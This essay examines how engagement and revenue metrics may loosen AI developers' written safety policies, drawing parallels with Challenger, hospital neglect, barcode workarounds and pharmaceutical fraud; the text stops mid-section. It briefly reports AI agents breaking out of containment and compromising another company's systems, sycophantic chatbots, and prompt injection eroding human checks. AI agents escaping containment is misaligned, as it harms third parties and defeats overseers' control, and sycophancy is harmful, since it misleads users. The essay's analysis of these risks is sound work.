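# How commercial metrics erode written safety policies inside AI developers

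## What the written policies are, and which numbers compete with them

Companies that build large AI models have written safety policies, meaning any documents that state limits on their models or on their own conduct. These policies cover how a model should behave and which tests it must pass before release. Most of these policies began as voluntary promises, and the company that wrote one can usually rewrite it. The same companies compete for users and income, and they track their progress with commercial metrics such as daily active users, retention (the share of users who come back), revenue and time to release.

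A written policy and a commercial metric can conflict over a small product change. Suppose a product team has a new version of a chatbot that is warmer and agrees with people more often, and in trials users like it and return more. But the company has a rule against flattery. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for instance, says the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant". The team has to decide whether to ship the new version. If it does, the team may ignore the rule the next time too, or someone may edit the rule to fit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced a very similar choice in April 2025.

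One such decision might matter little, but many of them, each reasonable at the time, could gradually loosen the rules. Researchers have found this pattern in hospitals, drug companies and engineering firms. For AI developers it is still a hypothesis, and some of their rules have become stricter.

### Four kinds of policy

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI ranks the instructions in the Model Spec by authority. "Root" rules, such as those against helping to build biological weapons, hold whatever a customer asks for. "Guidelines" can be overridden by a hint from context, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. OpenAI prefers to keep as many instructions as possible at guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. Under this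 ranking, OpenAI can weaken a rule without changing its wording by moving it down a level.

Anyone can read the Model Spec, and OpenAI put its text in the public domain in February 2025 with *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its main audience is employees, users, outside developers, researchers and policymakers rather than the model. The public version may leave out some detail.

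In a safety framework, a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a deployment, eight include conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision.

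OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. One of its thresholds, "High", applies to a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Frameworks are mainly for the staff who run the tests and the executives who decide on release, but the text is public. California's Senate Bill 53 now gives it some legal force by requiring large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In the passage METR quotes, though, the developer itself uses and describes the thresholds.

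Internal content standards are much more detailed, and outsiders rarely see them. Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Reuters reviewed a copy and reported its contents in a story that Global News carried in August 2025. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that it was authentic and, after Reuters asked questions, removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta has since called the inclusion of such material an error, as US senator Edward Markey noted in a letter to the company. Outsiders cannot easily reconcile that claim with the recorded approval, and they would have had no way of noticing if Meta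 had quietly edited the document a year earlier.

Launch criteria are the results a model must reach before release. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public rollout in July 2024, successive versions had to meet thresholds on "engagement and character steerability". Steerability is how faithfully a model stays in the role its creator gave it. Criteria like these would mainly be read by engineers and product managers, and outsiders know of Meta's through this research report. The report also describes safety and privacy protocols, but engagement is one of the two launch thresholds it names. Launch criteria can therefore include a commercial metric as well as a safety limit, such as the Preparedness Framework's promise about "High"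 models, which is in effect a launch criterion.

### From text to behaviour

Developers train a model to follow a specification rather than programming it in line by line. OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), and intended it as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who do reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people judge a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they preferred. OpenAI had yet to explore whether a model could learn directly from the text.

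The simplest way to train a model on a company's guidelines is with examples. People write or correct answers to fit the guidelines, and the model learns to imitate them. Using reward signals is more complicated. In the process that Nie and colleagues describe, annotators pick the better of two answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that reproduce those choices. If the two answers score a and b, the first has a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)) of being picked. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training then makes the chat model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

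The reward score depends heavily on what the company asks its annotators to prefer. Meta's annotators, for example, ranked answers by how engaging they were. A written rule affects the score directly only if someone turns it into a question for annotators or into some other part of the reward.

Ordinary users' behavior also influenced training. Nie and colleagues trained additional models to predict reactions such as a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and whether the person continued the chat within ten minutes. The data were noisy, and the team used only two of the signals, continuing the chat and the thumbs-up, to help select answers for the next round of training. Both closely resemble the numbers a growth team watches.

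Evaluations come last and check the result. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible. Outside researchers have built tests too. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their own developer's specification, and in its main analysis the model under test also acts as the judge. A model judging itself may miss its own mistakes, but a failing grade is harder to blame on an outsider's reading of the rules.

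A model's behaviour can differ from the written policy for reasons unrelated to money. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. It usually writes the document for a point up to three months ahead, so training lags behind. A model can also learn the wrong behaviour by accident, and training can never cover every situation that users produce. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A gap between the document and the product is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of commercial pressure.

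When training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI says it treats this as a serious bug and resolves the conflict by changing either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Changing the Model Spec must sometimes be right, because some rules turn out to be silly. But it also means the rules can be changed to allow something the model happens to do.

### Text, interpretation and practice

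A policy has three layers: text, interpretation and practice. The text is the wording. Interpretation is how staff, annotators and reviewers apply the wording to cases. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law to settle unforeseen questions. Practice is what the company trains and ships, and what the model then does.

The text of OpenAI's rule on upselling forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI. OpenAI interprets the rule with an example in which a user on the free plan, who is short of money, wonders about upgrading for quick coding hints and help with emails. The approved answer compares the plans and adds that the free one may serve the user well. The answer marked as a violation begins "You should definitely upgrade!" OpenAI also notes that in other contexts the assistant may recommend a paid plan as the best fit for someone's needs. The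 practice is what ChatGPT actually tells users who ask about upgrading.

The rule could loosen at any of these points. OpenAI could delete the sentence. Reviewers could interpret "best fit" so broadly that it covered most customers. Or the model could start upselling even though the sentence and the example were unchanged.

Outsiders can see a developer's written policies more easily than its practice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date and briefly describe updates to the Model Spec, including those in September, October and December 2025 and August 2026. Practice changes more often. The notes list no Model Spec update between December 2025 and August 2026, yet in March 2026 OpenAI changed one of ChatGPT's models to give fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, citing user feedback. The change probably removed little protection if the caveats were padding, but a reader who followed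 only the Model Spec would have missed it.

### The numbers on the other side

Daily active users and retention measure how many people use a product and whether they return. Thumbs-up ratings record that someone liked an answer when they read it. Complaints about refusals show where a model has turned down a harmless request, and one of the two questions Nie and colleagues consistently asked annotators was "is this a false refusal?" Revenue comes from subscriptions, business customers and, since early 2026, advertising in ChatGPT. In March of that year, OpenAI (2026) reported that its advertising pilot had had no impact on "consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads, so the company also measures trust. Release dates compete with safety testing too, because a rival may ship first if testing takes an extra week.

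These metrics are all reasonable to track. A model that refuses harmless questions is a poor product, and it also breaks OpenAI's rules, which tell the assistant never to refuse unless a higher instruction requires it. But a fall in refusals doesn't show whether the lost refusals were needless or needed. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, calls for providers to disclose whether they have tuned a given mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. It also presents the opposing view that training on what people prefer makes assistants broadly usable, while an assistant built around long-term well-being might come across as moralising and drive people away.

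The numbers also don't always favour the looser option. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. In March 2026 it trained another model to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", even though they presumably keep people clicking.

Companies usually use an A/B test to find out whether a change moves a metric. They split users at random, give one group the current version (A) and the other the new version (B), and compare what the groups do. Because the split is random, a big enough difference between the groups must come from the change. For example, if 40,000 of the 100,000 people in group A come back the next day and 41,000 of the 100,000 in group B do, version B has raised the return rate by 2.5%. Nie and colleagues ran such tests for seven days each. Of the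 eight models Meta deployed after the public launch, seven beat the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8% in the breadth of engagement (roughly, how many people chat) and 19.4% in its depth (roughly, how much they chat).

Few methods measure what users do in a week better than this. But a week is too short to reveal harm that builds over months, and averages can hide harm to a few people. If version B seriously harmed one user in 10,000, that would be ten people in the hypothetical group above, compared with a thousand extra returning users. The test also doesn't measure compliance with the written rule unless someone decided beforehand to include it.

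OpenAI has acknowledged the conflict in writing. The Model Spec section "No other objectives", which dates from September 2025, bars the assistant from pursuing "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In March 2026 OpenAI described the section as a commitment to optimise responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The section as it stood in October 2025 does not mention time on site, although its list of forbidden goals is open-ended. It also instructs the model, whereas the later description concerns the company's intentions in training it, so a model that never pursues revenue could still emerge from a series of tests in which the company kept whichever version earned the most.

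"Non-beneficial" leaves room for argument, since someone has to decide which minutes do the user good. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had promised without qualification, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also said that the company puts user trust and user experience above revenue. The two texts serve different purposes, so the softer wording in March doesn't prove that OpenAI retreated. But the team with the warmer chatbot could defend longer stays under the March wording by arguing that users enjoy the extra time and benefit from it, while the January wording would rule out longer stays as an aim.

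## When loosening a rule counts as erosion

Suppose the company does what the team with the warmer chatbot wants and starts to accept longer conversations as long as users enjoy them. Loosening the rule is recalibration if evidence showed that the old rule was too strict, and erosion if protection fell and nobody had evidence that the lower protection was enough. Drift is the neutral word for gradual change of either kind.

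Much of what researchers know about drift comes from accidents, because accident investigators get to read the files. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

### How NASA got used to burnt O-rings

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to reach the rings. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged would be "unacceptable", but NASA and Thiokol kept the basic design.

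The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, returned with 0.053 inches burnt off one O-ring, and nobody reported it to the top-level review before the next flight. A year later NASA became stricter on paper. Managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and they reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could destroy the shuttle. But the programme's rules required a backup, so in March 1983, a week before the next launch, NASA waived that requirement for this joint.

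The damage got worse in February 1984, when two rings eroded on one flight. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory. Based on that margin of about 5%, NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", which had previously been a sign that the design didn't work.

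In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past a primary ring and heated the backup. Thiokol warned that cold made this more likely and that the same thing might happen on the next flight, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Its analysis was 18 pages long, but by the time it reached the top-level review it had been reduced to a one-page chart that left out temperature.

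After a flight that April, inspectors found a ring in one nozzle joint that had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold until somebody resolves the problem or shows that it won't recur. He then waived it for the next six flights because he thought the leak test before launch had been too gentle to expose a bad ring, and later flights used a higher test pressure. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure and 88% at the highest.

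Meanwhile, the burden of proof had shifted. In 1981, anyone who wanted to fly with a burnt ring should have had to explain why that was safe. After 1984, a burn of up to 0.090 inches needed no new explanation, and someone who wanted to stop flying would have had to show that the next burn would be deeper. On the night of 27 January 1986, with freezing temperatures forecast for the morning, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had no data to quantify the danger but said he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

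The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) pointed out that NASA normally made engineers prove that a launch was safe, but before Challenger they had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, partly because NASA had classed O-ring erosion as acceptable and so had never paid for good tests in the cold, and Thiokol's managers overruled them.

### Mistake or calculation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, no disaster follows, and the departure comes to seem normal. In an interview for Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she blamed the launch on "NASA's institutionalised process of normalising signals of danger". This can happen without anyone being reckless. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's engineering experience to an "elastic waistband" because each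 burn that did no harm became evidence for accepting a bigger one.

*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) describes a rival account, the "amoral calculator", in which managers break a rule when the gain outweighs the likely penalty. Some managers do behave like this. Executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment admitted they had known it was illegal, and Ford's documents on the Pinto compared the cost of a redesign with a monetary value for the lives it would save. But when Peter Grabosky examined seventeen cases of misconduct in public bodies, he found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Companies may calculate more than public bodies do.

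The presidential commission came closer than Vaughan to blaming managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Managers who knew might have calculated that the risk was worth taking, but those who only should have known might have normalised it.

Neither account fits Challenger perfectly. Vaughan concluded that nobody broke a rule or knowingly gambled with lives, according to *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 book. Yet some people saw the danger clearly. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and a colleague later opened a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" Their managers probably didn't decide that a launch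 was worth seven lives, if only because losing a shuttle would wreck the schedule they were trying to protect. They could also point to many earlier approvals.

People at an AI developer who knowingly weigh safety against revenue may leave a memo that shows it, and the threat of a fine might stop them. People who have normalised a risk think they are following the rules, so there may be no such memo for researchers to find, and a fine would do little to deter them.

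### Other ways for rules to slip

Vaughan's theory is about what people come to regard as acceptable. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, started instead from the pressures people work under. He pictured work as a space with three edges. The business goes broke at the first, the staff have more work than they can bear at the second, and the work becomes unsafe at the third. Managers push work away from the first edge and workers push it away from the second, so it tends to move towards the third. People try small variations in how they work all the time, and the ones that save money or effort tend to last.

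Several layers of protection can make this worse, because nobody notices when one layer weakens while the others still hold. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. At an AI developer, one team might relax a model's training because it expects a filter to catch the bad answers, while another relaxes the filter because it expects the training to prevent them.

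Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Snook describes "practical drift", in which local units adapt a written procedure to suit their daily work. The adaptations work well until units that have adapted differently suddenly depend on each other, and each assumes that the other still follows the written procedure. Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) describes how organisations short of money and time move towards failure in small steps, each of which makes the next easier to justify. Dekker adds that the bodies meant to keep an organisation safe can drift along with it.

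John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them to, then keep the rules separate from daily work to avoid conflict between them, a practice called decoupling. Nils Brunsson went further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that stating a principle can make it easier to act against it, because the statement satisfies people who would otherwise object. If so, a gap between a company's policy and its conduct may exist from the day it publishes the policy, without any later drift.

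One company could fit several of these theories, but they differ in what an investigator should expect to find.

| Theory | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance (Vaughan) | The official limit moves after uneventful releases, and staff sincerely defend the new one |
| Migration to the boundary (Rasmussen) | Rules loosen fastest where costs or workload press hardest, and people use up any extra margin |
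| Practical drift (Snook) | The text stays the same while teams' habits diverge, and trouble appears where teams depend on each other |
| Drift into failure (Dekker) | Reviewers and regulators lower their standards together with the company |
| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan, Brunsson) | The text stays strict, or gets stricter, while practice ignores it from the start |

### A test for erosion

With these theories in hand, it is easy to make any relaxed rule look sinister. A usable test has to let good changes through. Four questions do most of the work:

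1. Did the change lower protection?
2. Did new evidence show that the lower protection is enough?
3. Would the reason given for the change justify the next step as well?
4. Would reviewers have accepted the whole change in one jump, given the evidence available now?

A change is erosion if it lowered protection without such evidence. People will usually disagree about whether the evidence is good enough, and the last two questions help when they do.

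Use without incident is often only weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle flew safely 24 times before Challenger was lost on the 25th launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the presidential commission on the accident, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the risk per flight is p, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24, which is 79% on the engineers' figure and almost 100% on the managers'. The safe flights therefore gave little reason to favour the managers' estimate over the engineers'. Millions of people using a chatbot produce evidence much faster, but only about harms that are common and visible enough for someone to count.

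Feynman also traced a written rule that changed in steps. To certify the shuttle's main engines for a given running time, NASA seems at first to have required two sample engines to run twice that long without failure. Inspectors then found cracks in some turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA set the limit for the blades at that same 1,375 seconds, which removed the safety factor of two. Finally, officials counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

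Feynman accepted that cracks in the blades might grow slowly enough for flying with them to be safe. But the fact that no blade has broken yet sets no limit on crack size, since it would also support flying with a bigger crack. Thiokol's figure of 0.095 inches for O-ring erosion was a better kind of reason because it set a limit, but NASA kept flying after the erosion of one ring exceeded it.

The one-jump question is whether people would have approved the total change in a single step. It catches changes that go unchallenged because each is small. Before 1981, for example, NASA would almost certainly not have approved a shuttle booster joint in which a ring might burn deeply and never seal. But the question needs the words "given the evidence available now". Otherwise, every policy that people improved gradually as they learned would fail it.

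### Three invented edits

A company's companion chatbot suggests a break after an hour of conversation. Users find the reminder annoying, so the company moves it to two hours and later to three, each time after a seven-day A/B test in which retention rose and complaints didn't. This loosening counts as erosion. It reduces protection for people who talk to the bot compulsively, and the tests measured whether users came back, which for those people may be the harm. The same reasoning would support four hours, or no reminder at all, and whoever wrote the original rule would hardly have agreed to drop it for a rise in retention.

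Another company tells its assistant to refuse every question about doses of common painkillers. Pharmacists read 2,000 of the refused conversations and find that in 1,960 of them, the user wanted to know how much was safe to take. The company then lets the assistant give the maximum dose printed on the packet, unless the user shows signs of wanting to harm themselves. The looser rule probably protects people better, since those who can't find out the safe dose may guess. That reason doesn't justify explaining lethal doses. This edit is a recalibration, even if it reduces refusals and raises revenue.

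The disputed case is a company that plans to cut safety testing before each release from six weeks to three, because automated tests now do much of the human testers' work. A rival is about to launch. On the company's last ten models, the automated tests caught 57 of the 60 serious problems that people had found. Whether that is enough depends on what the other three problems were and whether the next model will fail in the same ways as earlier ones. The company's reason limits how far it can cut testing, because the automated tests must keep catching what people catch, but nobody can check that once people have stopped looking. Sensible reviewers could disagree about this case, though the company could settle much of the argument by running both kinds of test on its next two models before cutting anything.

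### Hindsight, selection and strict rules

Critics of AI developers could easily misjudge past decisions through hindsight, because after a scandal any earlier edit to a safety policy looks like a step towards it. Feynman compared the shuttle launches that preceded the O-ring disaster to Russian roulette, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that only hindsight makes the comparison possible. A Russian roulette player knows that the gun may be loaded, whereas NASA's managers saw damage on some flights, none on others, and a series of decisions that each seemed right.

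The remedy is to judge each edit only on what people knew when they made it. The O-ring story is still fairly convincing by that standard. Ray's report dates from 1977, and inspectors found the 0.171-inch burn seven months before the accident. The evidence on temperature is less clear. Before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. They had those numbers, but it is much easier to choose the right comparison when you already know that cold was the problem.

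Selection bias is harder to deal with. Researchers mostly study drift that ended in disaster, and an organisation that relaxed a rule and came to no harm rarely gets an inquiry. The disasters alone can't show how often drift leads to one. Comparing parts of one organisation helps a little. Feynman found no sign of falling standards in the checking of the shuttle's computer software, where a separate group tested each program as a suspicious customer would, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which Vaughan (2024) calls her "negative case" because it mostly gets things right. These two examples show that drift isn't inevitable, but they are too few to show how common it is.

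Rules can also do harm by being too strict. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter at work, and that civil servants do so as a form of strike. He also thought that working close to a known limit could be safer than demanding a large margin, because people under pressure reduce large margins unpredictably. The test for erosion favours keeping whatever rule exists, which is a problem if the first rule was a guess. A company could address this by requiring evidence in proportion to the worst harm a looser rule could cause. It could relax a rule about swearing on the basis of user complaints, but it should need far more evidence to relax one about biological weapons.

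### The argument that AI developers are drifting

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) applies these ideas to the companies themselves. It takes four mechanisms from the research on drift and illustrates them with the Challenger disaster, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Production pressure makes safety work look like delay. At AI developers, the paper argues, this pressure comes from competition among a handful of companies and between the United States and China. Past success also creates false assurance. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible happens after its release, everyone concludes that the model and the tests were both fine. As a warning against this reasoning, the paper cites a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of containment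 and compromised another company's systems. The incident is evidence of weak containment, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had gradually relaxed it.

The third mechanism is structural secrecy, in which ordinary division of labour stops bad news from spreading. Operators at Three Mile Island were used to handling small faults informally, so the information never reached people who could have acted on it. At AI developers, safety and product teams work apart, and several safety researchers have left, complaining that their employers put products before safety. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and enforce the results.

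Others have seen the same pattern in AI products. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Rehberger argues that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security, and so gradually drop human checks.

The parallels are plausible, but Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy from three cases and don't measure drift at any AI developer. They cite four works, three of them from 2018 or earlier, to support their claim that the burden of proof has already shifted as it did at NASA. They also describe oversight as eroding, which is odd because by their own account it has barely begun. They acknowledge the main weakness, writing that "consistency is not proof". Researchers also leave and companies revise their frameworks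 when an organisation is learning under difficult conditions.

They suggest a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising risk. A company that is learning is likely to change its policies after new safety findings. One that is normalising risk is likely to change them after competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and to make their wording more permissive over time. Anyone could check the published versions of the safety frameworks for these patterns. Timing alone may not distinguish the two, because a major release can bring new safety findings and new competition in the same week. A researcher would still have to read the company's stated reason for a change and ask whether it would also justify loosening the policy further.

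## How rules loosened in hospitals, drug companies and engineering firms

Surviving records from hospitals, drug companies and engineering firms often show which rule people should have followed, which metric they were watching instead, and who might have stopped them.

### Mid Staffordshire

Many patients suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009 at a hospital in Stafford, England, run by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. *Public Enquiry into the Mid Staffordshire Hospital and NHS Foundation Trust* (2016), an easy-read account by another NHS trust, CNTW, describes how staff did not feed or clean some patients properly. For years, no one in authority took the problems seriously.

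Robert Francis, a barrister, investigated the trust and reported in 2010 that it had failed to give many patients acceptable care over a sustained period, according to XpertHR's *Mid Staffordshire public inquiry*. He then led a public inquiry into why the bodies responsible for monitoring the hospital had missed these failures. Before reporting in February 2013, he considered over a million pages of documents and the evidence of more than 250 witnesses, as he said in *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report* (2013).

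Nobody had relaxed the written rules. England had national standards for hospital care, and every trust declared each year whether it met them. The regulator checked only some of those declarations. Waiting times and finances got much closer attention. Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours. The trust also had to balance its budget, and it wanted to become a foundation trust, a status that brought more independence and required sound finances.

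In 2006–07 the trust set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts. The Healthcare Commission, the regulator at the time, later found that the wards had too few nurses and that the hospital sometimes moved emergency doctors from seriously ill patients to people with minor complaints who were about to pass the four-hour mark. A ward can get by with one nurse fewer for a while, so each cut probably looked acceptable to whoever approved it. The saving showed up in the accounts, but no target tracked whether patients were washed. The official announcement of the inquiry's findings, carried by Wired-Gov, blamed a system that had put "corporate self interest and cost control ahead of patients".

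The regional health authority and the Department of Health scrutinised the trust when it applied for foundation status, but neither they nor the local scrutiny committees and public involvement groups found systemic failings, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry*. The official bodies had mostly seen paperwork. The hospital's death rates helped to expose the neglect, but the main credit belongs to a group of patients and relatives who had seen the wards and kept complaining.

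Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) repeated the widely quoted figure of up to 1,200 deaths. That figure comes from comparing deaths at the hospital with the number expected from national averages. A gap between the two can reflect sicker patients or poor record-keeping as well as poor care, and it doesn't show that better care would have saved any particular patient.

The targets can't be the whole explanation either. Every emergency department in England worked to the four-hour limit, which did shorten waits, and most hospitals didn't neglect their patients on this scale. The limit and the budget directed managers' attention at Stafford, where staffing was already thin and the measures managers had to report each month could improve while care got worse.

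### Fifteen ways round a barcode

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examines a much narrower rule. Before giving a medicine, a nurse must scan the barcodes on the packet and the patient's wristband. A computer checks that this is the right patient, drug, dose, route and time, and warns the nurse if something doesn't match. The nurse can override the warning but has to record a reason.

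The researchers studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed nurses giving medicines, interviewed 29 of them, sat in on staff meetings and analysed a month of override records. They found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses scanned a packet without scanning the patient. Some muted the alarm to avoid disturbing people. Others printed spare copies of patients' wristbands and stuck them to doorjambs, supply cupboards and scanners, or wore several on their sleeves.

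In December 2005, nurses in four of the hospitals gave medicines 307,698 times and overrode the check on the medicine in 31,772 cases, or 10.3%. They overrode the check on the patient in 6,035 of 142,203 cases, or 4.2%. For more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, the recorded reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan. Another 5,062 involved a missing or unreadable barcode. Staff couldn't scan some barcodes because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan.

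The pressure was mostly time. Nurses had to give medicines on schedule, and flat batteries, bulky carts and chewed wristbands slowed the approved method. Nobody at the hospitals had decided to weaken the check. This looks like Snook's practical drift, in which people adapt a procedure to their work while the written version stays the same.

Some of the workarounds may have done no harm, and waking a sleeping patient to scan a wristband has its own drawbacks. The spare wristbands are harder to defend, because a nurse who scans a copy on the doorjamb can give a drug to the wrong person and the computer will still record a match. Overrides appear in the log, but a manager who used it to track compliance would have counted these scans, the most dangerous shortcut, as compliant.

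Koppel and colleagues didn't measure medication errors or harm to patients, so their counts can't show how dangerous the workarounds were. They also had no earlier baseline, so they couldn't tell whether workarounds had become more common. The hospitals had installed the systems between 2001 and 2005, and nurses may have been bypassing them since the first week. The counts may also be too low, because the nurses knew they were being watched and were probably more careful than usual. The researchers also suspected that hospitals had adopted some workarounds as "best practices", which the study would have missed because they no longer broke a rule.

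Even so, over one year in the four hospitals, 23,828 warnings from the checks apparently led staff to change what they were about to do. Koppel and colleagues concluded that hospitals should make the rule easier to follow than to avoid, since repeating it or adding more rules might not help. *"I know I shouldn't but …" the inevitable tension of using workarounds* (2025) describes nurses who still leave the computer in the corridor, memorise patients' details and give medicines from a printed list.

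John Banja, a medical ethicist, applied Vaughan's theory to health care in 2010. As *Adverse Moral Selection* (2026) summarises his account, staff seldom depart from standards out of malice and usually do so under pressure to perform, and serious departures can last for years until staff stop seeing them as wrong. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the reasons Banja gives. Staff argue that they couldn't get through their work if they followed every rule, or they break one to spare a patient discomfort. Experienced staff teach the shortcuts to new colleagues. People who notice a problem often keep quiet because they fear punishment or expect nothing to change. Banja was making an argument and didn't measure how often any of this happens.

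Newcomers may be the best people to object to loose practices, but only until they get used to them. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a study of hospital staff, one interviewee recalled a clinician from elsewhere who found the hospital's process for requesting blood for transfusions oddly loose, but after a while accepted that this was how things worked there.

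### Fraud at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, broke its rules knowingly. Drug manufacturers have to store samples of each product and test them at set intervals to show that the drug will last until its expiry date. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in penalties and settlements. It admitted that it had tested some drugs weeks or months after the dates it reported to America's Food and Drug Administration. It had also run tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, that should have been months apart. Staff refrigerated samples that were waiting to be tested, which can slow the decay that the tests are meant to detect.

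Ranbaxy had a commercial motive to file early, because in the United States the first company to challenge a patent with a generic version can win six months without competition from other generics. Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy manager, gathered evidence of false data inside the company in 2004 and took it to the FDA in 2005, eight years before the guilty plea.

A test may be late because of an innocent backlog, but anyone who writes an earlier date on it knows the real one, so that person's standards haven't shifted. NASA's engineers recorded the burnt O-rings openly and argued in writing that they were acceptable, whereas Ranbaxy hid its shortcuts from the regulator, as people tend to do when they know they are breaking a rule. If an AI developer invented a test result, that would be the same sort of fraud, and a theory of drift would add little to the explanation.

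### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA, which Ranbaxy had deceived, had its own targets to meet. Under a law passed in 1992, drug companies pay the agency fees, and in return it promises to review applications quickly. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six months for urgent ones, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average review had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Patients got new medicines sooner, and the legal standard for approval hadn't changed.

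In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether the rush to meet deadlines had affected the FDA's decisions. They showed that approvals had begun to cluster in the weeks before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted how many in each group later had problems.

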